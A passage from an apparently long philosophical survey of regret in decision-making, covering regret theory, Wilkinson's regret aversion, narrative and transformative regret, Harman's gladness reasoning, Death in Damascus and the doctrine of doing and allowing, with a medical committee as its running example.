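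The evidence for cycles has held up better. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, started from preference reversal, in which people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Some economists took this to show that preferences are not transitive, while others blamed the difference between choosing and pricing, or the way experimenters paid participants. They designed an experiment in which none of these other factors could produce systematic cycles, and still found cycles, in a pattern consistent with regret theory. Event splitting and the way the problems were presented were again possible explanations, but *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices* (1998) reports four further experiments in which the cycles reappeared and event splitting was not the cause.

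So the theory has lost much of its support from the evidence on alignment, but the evidence on cycles still supports it. Regret may not be what causes the cycles, since another way of comparing options in pairs could also produce them. Even if regret does cause them, that would not show that people are right to choose this way.

In *Why You'll Regret Not Reading This Paper*, Schroeder (2018) doubts that people care enough about regret for the theory to work. He imagines Aditya, who turns down a 90% chance of 10 million dollars for a certain 1 million. Suppose the extra 9 million is worth only as much to him as the first million. If the first million counts as 1, the gamble has an expected value of 1.8 and only a 10% chance of leading to regret. To justify playing safe, the regret would have to be more than eight times as bad as the million is good. An unrelated gift of 10 million dollars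 a week later would make up for only a quarter of it. Even if the extra 9 million were worth just a fifth of the first million, the regret would have to be 0.8 times as bad as the million is good. If Aditya also enjoys winning a gamble, the regret would have to be larger still.

The worked example of the common ratio effect is open to the same criticism. It assumes that the regret of missing 3,000 is three times as bad as the loss of the money. Smaller regrets can explain choices that are already close, but defenders of a theory that needs very large ones should say why people mind regret so much, and whether they ought to.

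### A moral reason to dislike being wrong

In *Regret Aversion*, Hayden Wilkinson (2024) offers a reason that does not depend on painful feelings. He defines regret aversion, roughly, as a preference for the option one chooses to turn out better, or perhaps a lot better, than its alternatives would have. He argues that, especially in moral decisions, this preference can reflect a partial concern for doing what is objectively best, meaning best given how things really are and not just given what one knows.

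Suppose the committee's treatment has a 30% chance of giving +300 and a 70% chance of giving −60. Approving has an expected value of 48, so a committee that maximises expected value approves. It does so knowing that approval is probably the wrong choice for its patients, who have a 70% chance of being better off without the treatment. A committee that cared only about doing what is objectively best would withhold approval. One that cared partly about this would weigh that 70% against the larger possible gain. It could have this concern without expecting to feel anything, and even if nobody would ever find out whether the treatment was safe.

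Regret aversion in this sense differs from risk aversion. Options A, B and C in the cycle each give a one-third chance of 1, of 2 and of 3. Someone who considers only each option's own results and their probabilities has no reason to prefer one option to another, however risk-averse they are. A regret-averse person does, because they care which option does better in the same state. Wilkinson therefore holds that regret aversion departs even from the decision theories that philosophers and economists have designed to accommodate risk aversion.

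By July 2026 he had changed his description of the preference slightly, defining it as a preference that one's chosen option be more likely to turn out better than the alternatives, or perhaps significantly better. The emphasis on likelihood matters a great deal, because someone who simply prefers whichever of two options is more often better will have cyclic preferences here. They prefer B to A because B is better in states 1 and 2, and they prefer C to B and A to C because the preferred option is again better in two states. This is the reverse of the cycle from regret theory, since this person accepts one large loss to avoid two small ones and Loomes and Sugden's chooser does the opposite.

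The chooser in regret theory and someone who only counts states could both say they avoid regret, but they disagree about the shape of *Q*. The first gives a large difference more than its proportional weight, while the second gives a difference of 2 the same weight as a difference of 1. Someone who accepts that regret matters must therefore still decide whether it is worse to be badly wrong or to be wrong often.

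The disagreement is stark when an enormous result has a tiny probability. Imagine a treatment that has a one-in-a-million chance of doing 100 million units of good and otherwise does 60 units of harm. Its expected value is about +40. Philosophers call it fanatical to accept such gambles however small the chance, provided the prize is large enough, and many think something must be wrong with a theory that requires it. Wilkinson (2026) also argues that regret aversion correctly identifies the problem and fixes it. The treatment will almost certainly be worse than doing nothing, which counts heavily against it for someone who wants to do what is actually best.

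Regret aversion of the kind Loomes and Sugden described would make fanaticism worse. With the *Q* from the earlier examples, the weighted case for this treatment outweighs the case against it by about a million to one, compared with less than two to one under expected value. Adding a fixed bonus for being likely to choose correctly is not enough, since a large enough prize would outweigh it. To resist all such gambles, a person has to limit how much any difference can count, however large.

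Wilkinson's verdict has also become more favourable. In 2024 he asked whether regret aversion is irrational and answered "Perhaps". Two years later he asked whether it is rational and answered "Plausibly, yes", adding that rationality may even require a concern for the objectively best. He still concedes that regret aversion violates several plausible and widely held principles, presumably including transitivity, given the cycles. He leaves open whether these violations are a decisive objection to regret aversion, or whether regret aversion is a decisive objection to every normative decision theory so far proposed.

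His earlier abstract argues that the costs of regret aversion also apply to any other plausible way of having a partial concern for what is objectively best. If he is right, someone who insists on transitive preferences cannot keep that concern by describing it differently. They must choose entirely on what their evidence supports, and give no weight to the thought that they are probably doing the wrong thing.

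### Regret and the story of a life

Schroeder's criticism of regret theory leads him to a different account. He accepts that regret hurts and that anyone who minds it has some reason to consider it. But people who ask what they would regret when choosing a partner or a career do not ask this when choosing soap, and he wants to know why.

One of his characters, Dwight, has spent eight years building a company. A large competitor offers to buy it and double everyone's salary, but plans to drop the product, which Dwight is proud of. He suspects he would be happier after the sale. But he thinks he could deeply regret selling if things went badly, and he can't imagine regretting keeping the company, even if it did poorly, so he declines. Another character, Reginald, has had a promising first date with Adele when he hears from Clara, with whom he has had a series of missed chances over many years.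 A relationship with Adele is more likely to work out, but he would always regret missing Clara again and would not regret losing Adele in the same way, so he arranges to see Clara.

These regrets depend on more than the size of the loss. Dwight and Reginald expect to regret most what they will keep thinking about. Regret also depends on what people will know about the option they missed. Crystal, a doctor applying for further training, has doubts about a famous hospital and prefers two others. She ranks the famous one first anyway and hopes that it turns her down. If the computer system that assigns places then sent her elsewhere, she would know that she could never have gone to the famous hospital, so she could not regret missing it.

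Schroeder's explanation is that people care about authoring their own lives. A major life decision is one a person knows in advance they will probably have to include whenever they tell the story of how they got where they are. Narrative regret, as he calls it, is an obstacle to accepting that story as one's own. It can stop people from getting on with their lives, so it is easier to see why someone would care about it than about an ordinary bad feeling. He concedes that people can often escape it by telling a different story, such as one in which a failure taught them something, but that may not be the story they hoped to tell.

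Even this doesn't fully satisfy him. Each of his characters feels torn until they think about regret, and then feels clear. Giving regret a very high value could explain why it decides their choice, but not why it clears up their confusion. He thinks a version of the idea that regret is a heuristic, a guide to other reasons, explains the clarity better.

He claims only that such reasoning is intelligible, not that everyone should follow it. It also seems to apply best to decisions about one's own life. Dwight may give up money for a story he can live with, and his team agrees with him. But a committee member who withheld a good treatment because approving it might spoil the story of her career would be giving her own life too much importance compared with the patients' lives.

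### Regret as a warning that one may change

Some decisions change people's values, so those who later feel regret no longer have the values they had when they chose. Howard considers medical decisions of this kind in *Transformative Choices and the Specter of Regret*. She draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, which teaches a person something they could learn only by going through it, changes what they care about, or both.

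One of her cases concerns patients whose lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, has returned. Many choose very intense chemotherapy with a stem cell transplant, which can mean a month of isolation in hospital. They tend to see death as the only alternative, so they feel they have no choice. Afterwards, a significant number say they would not agree to the treatment again. Palliative care, which aims at comfort, only then looks to them like an option they could have taken.

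If 80% of the people who buy a certain car regret it, a buyer can infer that something is wrong with the car, perhaps that it breaks down or quickly loses value. The regret matters only because it points to a fault the buyer already cares about. Howard argues that cancer patients considering the treatment are in a different position. They already know it will be painful, and most have had chemotherapy before, so other patients' regret need not point to a fact they have overlooked. It may instead show that the treatment changes what people care about.

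She gives a more trivial example. She regrets the first time she tasted a very good wine, because it spoiled her enjoyment of the cheap wine she can afford. She doesn't think she made a mistake. She took a reasonable risk and it turned out badly, partly because it changed her. This is a further reason to reject the narrow view that regret is fitting only after a mistake, since she couldn't have known what her later tastes would be, however careful she was.

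Howard concludes that predicted regret can rationally inform such decisions, because it makes people confront the fact that their values and priorities may change in ways they cannot anticipate. A patient who takes this seriously may still choose the transplant, but she has a reason to ask whether survival, which now seems to outweigh everything else, will always matter to her in the same way. Howard also warns that people can easily distort and abuse this reasoning. Doctors sometimes refuse younger women's requests for sterilisation because they expect the women to regret it. *Should I Care?* (2026) discusses this practice in questioning the common aversion to regrettable choices.

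### Acting and holding back

None of these views gives a fixed advantage to acting or failing to act. Like minimax regret, regret theory's formula does not depend on the default, so the committee's threshold would still be about 0.32 if patients would get the treatment unless the committee banned it. A committee that preferred whichever option was more likely to turn out better would have a threshold of 0.5, regardless of the default.

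Schroeder's characters differ on whether to act. Dwight leaves things as they are, while Reginald gives up a promising start with Adele to pursue someone else. Schroeder adds that different details could reverse Reginald's choice. If Adele worked with him and seemed likely to end up with his best friend, he might regret losing her more. In Howard's cases, an omission can transform a person as much as an act can. For example, a parent who declines a vaccine may have to live through a child's serious illness.

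Acts and omissions are treated asymmetrically when people regret them differently. Suppose the committee would feel twice as much regret over approving a harmful treatment as over an equally large mistake in withholding one. With *Q* otherwise unchanged, its threshold rises from about 0.32 to 0.40. What the committee expects to learn can have a larger effect. Early versions of regret theory assumed that people always learn what the other option would have given them. If the committee instead expects never to learn that a treatment it withheld was safe, and so to feel no regret, its threshold rises to 0.49. This gives it a reason to withhold that depends entirely on not finding out, although patients lose just as much whether or not it does.

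Howard cites studies in which parents who were reluctant to vaccinate predicted more regret if a vaccine harmed their child than if an equally serious harm followed from not vaccinating. So they may be trying to avoid regret rather than simply favouring inaction. Howard doesn't think the pain of that regret should count in their decision, even as a tie-breaker, because what matters is the child's health. Wilkinson's argument avoids this objection, because concern for what is objectively best is concern for how things turn out for the child. But it gives the parents no reason to count a harm from vaccinating more heavily than an equal harm from not vaccinating. For that, they would need to hold that causing a harm is worse than allowing it.

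## The view that foreseen regret is no reason to choose otherwise

Some philosophers think that the prospect of regret should carry little or no weight in a choice. On this view, once the parents have compared the risks of the vaccine with those of the disease, they have nothing more to consider. The same goes for a committee that has filled in the treatment table and settled on its probabilities. Approving a harmful treatment would be regrettable because patients would lose 60 units, but the table already includes that loss. If the committee subtracted more because the loss would be regrettable, it would count the same harm twice.

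The table leaves out the pain of regret, which is a separate harm. So anyone who wants to ignore foreseen regret altogether also needs to argue that this pain shouldn't affect the choice.

### Whether regret is ever reasonable

The philosopher Rüdiger Bittner took the most radical position in a 1992 paper, *Is It Reasonable to Regret Things One Did?*, where he argued that it is not. McQueen (2017) explains in *When Should we Regret?* that Bittner thinks people who regret acting badly only add the misery of regret to the misery of what they did. A reasonable person would admit the wrong, attend to its effects and move on without the pain. Bittner suggests that such a person might understand the past better, because regret can distort how people see it.

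McQueen's first objection is that regret is useful, because people who want to avoid its pain take more care over their decisions. The experiment in which players overpaid for a deal gives this some support, since the players' regret accounted for how much they cut their next offer. McQueen's second objection is that feeling bad about an action may be part of judging it wrong. If someone apologises for hurting a friend but adds that they don't regret it, the friend may doubt that they understand what they did.

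Even if Bittner is right that it is unreasonable to regret what one has done, that shows little about whether to consider future regret when choosing. A patient who knows that she would spend years regretting an operation has some reason to avoid those years, whether or not her regret would be reasonable. Bittner himself complains that regret is miserable. His argument supports trying not to feel regret, but people can ignore the prospect of it only if they expect to succeed.

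### The Justified Decision Perspective

McQueen defends a more moderate view, the Justified Decision Perspective, which says that people should not regret a decision that was justified for the kind of person they were when they made it. A decision is justified if it made sense given the person's values, projects and commitments, and the reasons they had access to at the time. Facts they could not have known and reasons that arose later don't count against it.

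One of his characters, Sam, loves trying new food. She orders an exotic dish and gets sick. Another, David, knows that alcohol makes him ill and tiresome, but orders a strong cocktail to impress a date and ruins the evening. If they could go back with only the information they had then, David would have good reason to choose differently and Sam would not. So David should accept his regret and learn from it, while Sam should resist hers. If she doesn't, she may order something dull next time and miss a dish she would have loved.

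The view also applies to whole careers. Kim, a 48-year-old investment banker, no longer finds meaning in her work and wishes she had become an environmental activist. At 25 she enjoyed finance and thought it worthwhile, and she could not have known she would change. McQueen concludes that she has good reason to change jobs but should resist regretting the career she has had. A committee that approved a treatment with a 90% chance of being safe would be in a similar position if the treatment proved harmful. Its members should withdraw the treatment and might well be sad for the patients, but they should not reproach themselves.

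Kim's case also shows that the standard works less well for changes of conscience than for changes of taste. She is troubled partly by her company's vast profits in a world with so much poverty. If she is right to be troubled, she may have learned something that was already true when she was 25, and it seems odd that she should not regret her part in those profits merely because her younger self didn't care.

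McQueen argues that because people should not regret justified decisions, they should not worry beforehand about regretting them. He makes an exception for regret that a person can predict. For example, someone who always regrets overeating has a reason to stop before they are full. But he thinks the possibility of regret should not count against a decision such as having a child or changing career, because a person cannot know beforehand how the experience will change them.

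This last step needs more argument. A person who has no idea what a new life will feel like can still know how many others came to regret choosing it, as with the transplant patients Howard describes. That figure is available when the person decides, so McQueen's own standard seems to let them consider it. To rule it out, he would need to show that later regret is a poor guide even when people can predict it.

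### Why later gladness can mislead

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, comes closer to showing this, though she writes mainly about gladness. People often decide by imagining how they will feel afterwards. One evening, she wondered whether to work on a paper or see a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and concluded that she should work. This looks like good reasoning.

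But a fourteen-year-old girl could reason the same way about having a baby. If she conceives now, she will love her child and be glad she did. She would be wrong to conclude that she should conceive now, since her life would go much better if she waited. If she waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will love that child and be glad she waited, so the same reasoning would support both choices.

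Harman also rejects the conclusion that the girl cannot choose wrongly, because it would still be unreasonable for her to conceive at fourteen. Nor should people choose whatever they would be most glad about. In another of Harman's examples, Mary has four children and is only just coping. A fifth would make the whole family considerably worse off, but once the child was born, Mary could not bear the thought of its not existing. She would be more intensely glad of the child than of a prudent decision not to have one, but she still should not have it.

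The mistake comes from a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she will then be in no worse a position to know the facts or judge their value. Many philosophers accept a similar principle for beliefs, since beliefs aim at the truth and the truth about a given matter does not change. But reasonable preferences can change even when nobody learns anything, because people come to love particular people. The young mother may admit that things would have been better if she had waited, and still reasonably not wish that she had, because she loves her child. She could not have had that reason before she loved the child.

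Harman's other main case concerns parents deciding whether to give a deaf baby a cochlear implant, which would enable him to hear. If they don't, deafness will shape his character, and they will love the man he becomes and be glad they left him deaf. She argues that this gives them no reason to refuse the implant. She also claims that it is considerably worse to be deaf than to hear, which many deaf people dispute, but her objection to the principle does not depend on this claim. Since attachment can make people glad that they acted, like the girl in the first example, or glad that they didn't, like these parents, later gladness doesn't favour either choice.

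Reasoning from expected gladness is still often sound. Finishing the paper really was better than seeing the film, which explains both why Harman should have worked and why she would be glad she did. Gladness is a sign that the choice was right, except when something else explains the gladness, such as love for a particular person, misleading evidence or a drug that warps one's judgement.

### Whether the argument carries over to regret

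It is less clear that foreseen regret fails as a reason in the same way. Harman considers a person who will reasonably be glad if she does something and reasonably regret not doing it. Harman's examples don't show that such a person could be wrong to go ahead, because the girl and the parents in them will be glad whatever they do.

A counterexample would have to involve what Harman calls a reasonable aversion, the reverse of love, which would make someone reasonably wish they had not done what was in fact best. She considers torture, which would make almost anyone wish they had chosen differently. But it doesn't seem that a mother could reasonably regret accepting torture if it was the only way to save her child's life. Harman leaves open whether there are any reasonable aversions.

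A surgeon might give the only available liver to the patient most likely to survive, and later marry the widow of the patient who died. She may come to love his children and wish, for their sake, that she had saved their father. If love can make the young mother's gladness reasonable, it might also make the surgeon's regret reasonable, even though her decision was right.

Such cases are probably rare, and regret should be better evidence than gladness of whether a choice was a mistake. People usually become attached to the life they have, so they tend to be glad of it even after a poor choice. Someone who regrets a choice does so despite this tendency. But regret can still come from changed values, as Kim's does.

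### Regret and a person's wellbeing

Doctors who refuse to sterilise younger women usually appeal to the patient's own good. *Will I Regret This? Should I Care?* (*Journal of Applied Philosophy*, 2026) responds to that appeal by separating three ways in which regret could matter to how well a person's life goes. Regret could harm the person, indicate that something else has harmed them, or keep them from some benefit. The article rejects all three and concludes that people are wrong to give priority to regret when making decisions.

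Suppose a woman of 28 asks for sterilisation, and her doctor expects her to want children at 40. Her regret at 40 would not show that the operation had harmed her, since she might have had twelve good years that she valued partly because she had no children. She could also still enjoy the rest of her life despite the regret. If the doctor refuses, she has to live with the risk of a pregnancy she doesn't want, and she may regret having accepted the refusal, so the doctor should consider that possible regret as well as the regret that might follow the operation.

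The claim that regret is not itself harmful is the hardest of the three to accept, because Bittner's case against regret depends on regret being miserable. A more cautious claim is that the pain of regret counts like any other pain, but is usually small compared with what else is at stake. That would be enough to criticise the doctors. The claim that regret does not reliably indicate harm is also weaker than it may look, because a sign that is unreliable in general can be reliable in particular circumstances.

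### Death in Damascus

A different objection is that some people will regret whatever they do. Gibbard and Harper illustrate this with an old story in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). A man in Damascus meets Death, who looks surprised and tells the man he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

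Now suppose the man knows how Death works. Death has an appointment book, written weeks in advance using very reliable predictions of where people will be. The man will die only if the book names the city he is in.

| | Book names Damascus | Book names Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in Damascus | Dies | Lives |
| Goes to Aleppo | Lives | Dies |

Suppose living is worth 1 and dying 0, and the predictions are right 90% of the time. If the man first thinks there is a 60% chance that the book names Damascus, going to Aleppo has an expected value of 0.6 and staying 0.4, so he decides to go. But his decision is evidence about what the book predicted, and he now thinks there is a 90% chance that it names Aleppo. Going is then worth 0.1 and staying 0.9, so he regrets his decision before he has set out. If he decides to stay instead, the figures reverse and he wishes he were leaving.

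He foresees regret whichever city he chooses, so trying to avoid it can't help him decide. Minimax regret doesn't favor either city, since the largest possible regret is 1 for both.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, nevertheless defends a principle he names after Edith Piaf, who sang "Non, je ne regrette rien". Piaf's maxim rules out, as irrational, any decision that a person can already tell she will regret. He makes this precise by requiring that how desirable an option is to someone now should equal the average of how desirable they expect it to be later:

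*D*(now) = expected value of *D*(later).

This allows for taking risks. If a treatment has a 90% chance of being safe, the committee may later value approving it at 100, if it proves safe, or at −60, if it doesn't. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is 84, which is also how much the committee values approval now. The committee can foresee that it may regret approving the treatment, but it can't foresee that it will.

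Arntzenius argues for the principle by imagining a friend who shares your values and starting beliefs, and who then learns something he isn't allowed to tell you, though he can advise you what to do. Surely you should take his advice. Your future self, if she differs from you only in knowing more, is in the same position as the friend. So if you expect your better-informed self to prefer another option, you should prefer it now.

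In an example that Arntzenius borrows from the philosopher Andy Egan, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to press it, provided he isn't one himself, and he thinks it very unlikely that he is. But he also thinks that only a psychopath would be likely to press it. As a result, he will regret either decision. If he decides to press, he will fear that he is about to die and wish he had decided not to, while if he decides not to press, he will be confident that he isn't a psychopath and wish he had decided to.

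Arntzenius's solution is for Johnny to deliberate in small steps rather than jump to a firm decision. At each step, he should become slightly more confident that he will do whatever currently looks better, revise his other beliefs to match, and compare the options again. He stops when he has no reason to change his mind further, which happens when he thinks there is about a one-in-ten chance that he will press. In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) applies the same method to Damascus. The man ends up thinking that he is equally likely to go or stay, and that the book is equally likely to name either city. Both options then have an expected value of 0.5, so he has nothing to regret.

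But the man still has to be somewhere tomorrow. Armendt treats the choice as a tie that he must break somehow, and once he knows which way he has broken it, his regret seems bound to return. Arntzenius is not entirely happy with his own solution. He admits that it is odd for a decision theory to assess how confident people should be that they will do something, rather than which acts are rational.

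In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2011) accepts much of the method but rejects the maxim, holding that a person can rationally choose something she knows she will regret. She must first use all the relevant information she can get at no loss. Joyce compares her to a blackjack player who could estimate her chances and ask for another card without looking at her face-down card. That would be silly, because she loses nothing by looking. Similarly, the man should consider what his leaning towards Aleppo indicates about the book before he sets off. After that he may go to either city, even though he will wish he had gone to the other.

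In slides for an earlier talk, Joyce (2009) also sets out a weaker principle. It applies only when people have an option they would not regret, and it forbids them to choose one they will regret. The man in Damascus has no option he would not regret, so the principle leaves him free to choose. His story therefore refutes an absolute ban on choices people expect to regret, but it does little to show that a committee with an option it would not regret should ignore that fact.

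### When foreseen regret is good evidence

The strongest reply to the sceptics is that foreseen regret can be a sign that one is neglecting something. Suppose a committee member has worked through the figures and favours approving a treatment, but when she imagines announcing the decision, she expects to regret it. She asks herself why and remembers that the trial left out patients over 70, who will make up half of those treated. Her reason to hesitate is the risk to these older patients. Once she has included that risk in her assessment, she should not also count the regret against approval, because that would count the risk twice.

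She may not always be able to find the reason, and then the question is how well her misgivings have tracked bad decisions in the past. Suppose she thinks the treatment is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and that she has had such misgivings about 60% of harmful treatments and 30% of safe ones. Her misgivings should lower her probability that this one is safe from one half to one third:

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 1/3.

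This is below 0.375, where approving and withholding have equal expected value, so she should now withhold approval. If she has had misgivings about safe and harmful treatments equally often, her misgivings are not evidence either way, and she should still approve.

Foreseen regret is strongest as evidence when a person expects to keep the same values and know more, as Arntzenius's friend does. The overeater has this kind of evidence because he has been through many such meals and still dislikes feeling too full. The evidence is much weaker when the regret would come from changed values. The woman who wants sterilisation may want children at 40 without having discovered any fact she overlooked at 28. Her doctor can reasonably ask whether she has considered that she might change, but her later wishes do not automatically take priority over her present ones.

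Foreseen regret is also poor evidence against a choice when the person would have learned only how the choice turned out. The committee knows that if it approves the treatment and the treatment proves harmful, it will wish it had not. But it has already allowed for that possibility by giving harm a probability of 10%, and vividly imagining the injured patients doesn't make harm more likely.

The absence of foreseen regret can also mislead. If the committee's members expect not to regret withholding the treatment only because they would never find out that it was safe, that expectation is no evidence that withholding is the better choice.

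## The view that harm done is worse than harm allowed

Parents may refuse a vaccine that might harm their child simply because they believe that causing a harm is worse than allowing an equal one, without appealing to regret. Philosophers call this view the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing. In its usual form, the doctrine is that, other things being equal, a person needs stronger reasons to do a harm than to allow an equal one. A benefit large enough to justify letting someone die may therefore be too small to justify killing someone.

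### Foot's cases

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compared two cases in which one person's death would save five. In the first, rioters will kill five hostages unless a judge finds the culprit for a crime. The judge doesn't know who did it, but could frame an innocent man and have him executed. In the second, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from a track where five men are working to a track where one is. Foot tried to explain why most people think that the driver should steer towards the one man but that the judge must not frame anybody.

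A traditional explanation appeals to intention. The judge needs the innocent man to die, whereas the driver would be delighted if the man on the track escaped. Foot thinks intention matters much less than it seems to. She imagines a hospital that could save five patients by making a certain gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient who can't be moved. His death would be no use to the doctors, but it still seems wrong to make the gas. Yet most people accept that doctors with a scarce drug may divide it among five patients who each need a fifth of it, and let a sixth patient who needs all of it die. Those doctors are choosing whom to help, whereas making the gas would injure one patient to help others.

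Foot therefore distinguishes negative duties, such as the duty not to injure people, from positive duties to help them, and holds that negative duties are generally stricter. The tram driver will kill someone whichever way he steers, so his negative duties conflict and he should do the least injury. The judge would have to break a negative duty to fulfil a positive one. Even a very strict positive duty carries less weight than a negative duty. For example, a parent may not commit murder to get food for starving children.

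Omissions can still be blameworthy on this view. Foot says that a man can murder his child by starvation as well as by poison. She also says that there is surely something wrong with people who let distant strangers starve, but she denies that letting them starve is the same as sending them poisoned food. She does not claim that injuring one person to help others is always wrong, however many lives are at stake.

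Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defends the similar view that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he separates justification from blame. The police may enter a home for reasons that would not justify a neighbour entering, but if they have no good reason, their break-in is at least as bad as the neighbour's. Similarly, letting someone die may take less justification than killing them, but an unjustified omission can be as bad as an unjustified killing. Quinn can therefore accept James Rachels's judgement that a man who planned to drown his cousin, but instead watches him drown, is no better than one who drowns his cousin himself.

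Some failures to help need no justification, unlike pushing a stranger into a river. Fiona Woollard, interviewed in 3:16 AM's *on doing and allowing harm*, says that she has a moral reason to run a marathon for a life-saving charity, but that nobody can demand that she justify not running one.

### Why people might need this protection

Foot's cases suggest that many people distinguish doing from allowing, but leave open whether they are right to. Quinn begins his answer by distinguishing two kinds of agency. In positive agency, a person's most direct contribution to a harm is an action, while in negative agency it is a failure to act. But suppose a passenger could stop a train before it hits someone tied to the track, and lets it run because it is taking him where he wants to go. Quinn thinks that the passenger kills, even though he only fails to act, because the train is acting on his behalf.

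Quinn then argues that people's bodies can belong to them only if they have special protection against positive agency. Suppose morality let others injure a man whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose. If he would lose 10 units and they would gain 11, they could injure him without asking. If they would gain only 9, they could not. His refusal would make no difference in either case. Quinn concludes that the man's body would in effect belong to the community. For it to be his own, his say over it must sometimes override other people's greater needs.

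The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder objects that this doesn't explain why people should be protected against harm done in particular. A morality could instead give priority to rights over the upper half of the body, and people would still have a say that sometimes outweighed others' needs.

Woollard fills this gap with the idea of imposition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Someone who pushes a boulder onto a man imposes on him, because an unbroken sequence leads from her behaviour to an effect on his body. If she were always morally required to block falling boulders with her own car, his needs would determine how she used her property, which would also be an imposition. Woollard argues that for people's bodies and belongings to be their own, they need both protection from harm that others do and permission to allow some harm. This is a better answer to Howard-Snyder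 than Quinn's, because it identifies something that is wrong with doing harm in particular. It doesn't settle how much more justification doing harm needs, or how much harm a person may allow.

Ownership also affects what counts as doing harm. On Woollard's account, someone who removes a barrier belonging to the victim can be doing harm, whereas someone who withholds her own property allows it. Under Jeff McMahan's more detailed test, removing protection counts as allowing harm only if the person who removes it also provided it, and it either needs more from them or has not yet started to work. By this test, a company that stops making its own treatment allows patients to get worse, while a committee that bans the treatment harms them if the treatment was safe.

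Suppose the committee again gives double weight to any harm it does. Approving a new treatment that is harmful then counts as −120, so the committee approves only if the probability of safety is above 120/220, or about 0.55. Banning a safe treatment that patients already use does 100 units of harm, which count as 200, while leaving a harmful one on sale allows 60. The committee therefore bans a treatment already in use only if the probability of safety is below 60/260, or about 0.23. At a probability of 0.4, it would refuse to approve a new treatment but would not ban the same treatment if it were already on sale.

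### Agent-regret

In an example from Bernard Williams, a careful lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. Williams used the term "agent-regret" for what people expect the driver to feel. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman, 2014) describes it as distress at the bad consequences of acts for which a person is causally but not morally responsible. A passenger in the lorry may be just as sad about the child and wish just as strongly that things had gone otherwise, but only the driver can think "I killed her". His friends will rightly tell him that it wasn't his fault, but Williams points out that people would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too readily.

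Formal regret leaves out the difference between doing harm and allowing it. If that difference matters, regretting what one did differs in kind from regretting that something happened, because it concerns one's own part in the harm. It may also call for a different response. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* draws on tort law and restorative justice for ways of responding to people who cause accidents without blaming them. For example, a driver who accidentally hits a child through no fault of his own might owe the parents a visit or an apology.

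However, the feeling doesn't establish the doctrine. It might be irrational, a possibility Sussman's question raises. Even if it is rational, we can't use the driver's case to determine how strong a justification for doing harm has to be, because he was justified in driving.

It is also unclear whether agent-regret requires an action. Suppose a doctor decides against an operation on good evidence, and her patient dies of something the operation would have cured. Only she can truthfully say "I decided not to operate", just as only the driver can truthfully say "I killed her". Jonathan Bennett, who rejects the moral importance of doing and allowing, argues that failing to prevent a harm one could have prevented is quite unlike having nothing to do with it. The doctor's agency is involved in the death, although she did not cause it as the driver did.

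Many omissions do not seem to be enough for agent-regret. Millions of people could have given the money that would have saved a particular child, but hardly any of them could feel about her death as the driver does. The doctor's case seems different because the decision was hers to make. A lifeguard who was properly watching one end of the pool while someone drowned at the other might feel as the doctor does. If so, agent-regret depends at least partly on who was responsible for a decision, and it supports the doctrine less than the lorry driver's case first suggests.

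### When the harm is only possible

Driving, vaccinating and performing surgery all carry some risk of killing someone. A person who thinks it is always wrong to kill the innocent, whatever the benefits, can't sensibly extend this ban to every risk of killing, since that would forbid driving. One proposal is that the ban applies only when the risk is above some threshold.

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, examine this proposal using the case of a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him. If he is starting it on purpose, shooting him defends the ten against a murderer, but if he doesn't realise what he is doing, shooting him kills an innocent man.

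Suppose the rule forbids shooting a skier if the chance that he is innocent is above 5%. Two skiers each threaten a different group of ten, and each has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. The rule permits shooting each skier individually, but the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so it forbids shooting both. Someone who acts on both permissions will therefore have done something the rule forbids. With 17 such skiers, the chance of killing at least one innocent person would be just over half.

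One reply relies on individualism, the idea that moral protections belong to people separately. *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) brings this idea into the debate. If it is right, each skier can object only to the 4% chance that he is an innocent victim, and nobody faces a 7.84% chance. This works well for the two skiers, but it doesn't help when both risks fall on the same person, as when a doctor gives one patient two drugs that each have a 4% chance of killing her. It also means that imposing a 4% risk on each of a thousand people is no more forbidden than imposing it on one, although about 40 of them would die.

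Another reply applies the threshold to a whole plan, so a person who intends to shoot both skiers is not permitted to do so. But then two people could permissibly shoot one skier each, while one person could not permissibly shoot both. A driver might also reach her lifetime limit on risk and have to stop driving, even if she had never hurt anyone.

A different solution drops the threshold and weights each possible harm by its probability, counting harm done more heavily than harm allowed. *The paralysis argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019) adopts this approach from the philosopher Seth Lazar. Suppose killing an innocent skier counts as much as letting 100 people die. A 4% chance of killing one then counts as much as letting 4 people die, which is fewer than the 10 people the shot would save. With two skiers, the risk counts as 8 deaths and the shots would save 20 people, so anyone who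 may shoot each skier may shoot both.

MacAskill and Mogensen also give a reason to doubt that any single threshold could work. Suppose that pressing a button brings a modest benefit and has a chance just below the threshold of killing one person. If the button would instead kill a million people with the same probability, nobody should press it without thinking again. Weighting harms by their probability explains why. An absolutist can't do this, because if killing the innocent is infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any ordinary benefit. The solution is available to someone like Foot, who doesn't say that injuring one person to help others is always wrong.

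### The paralysis argument

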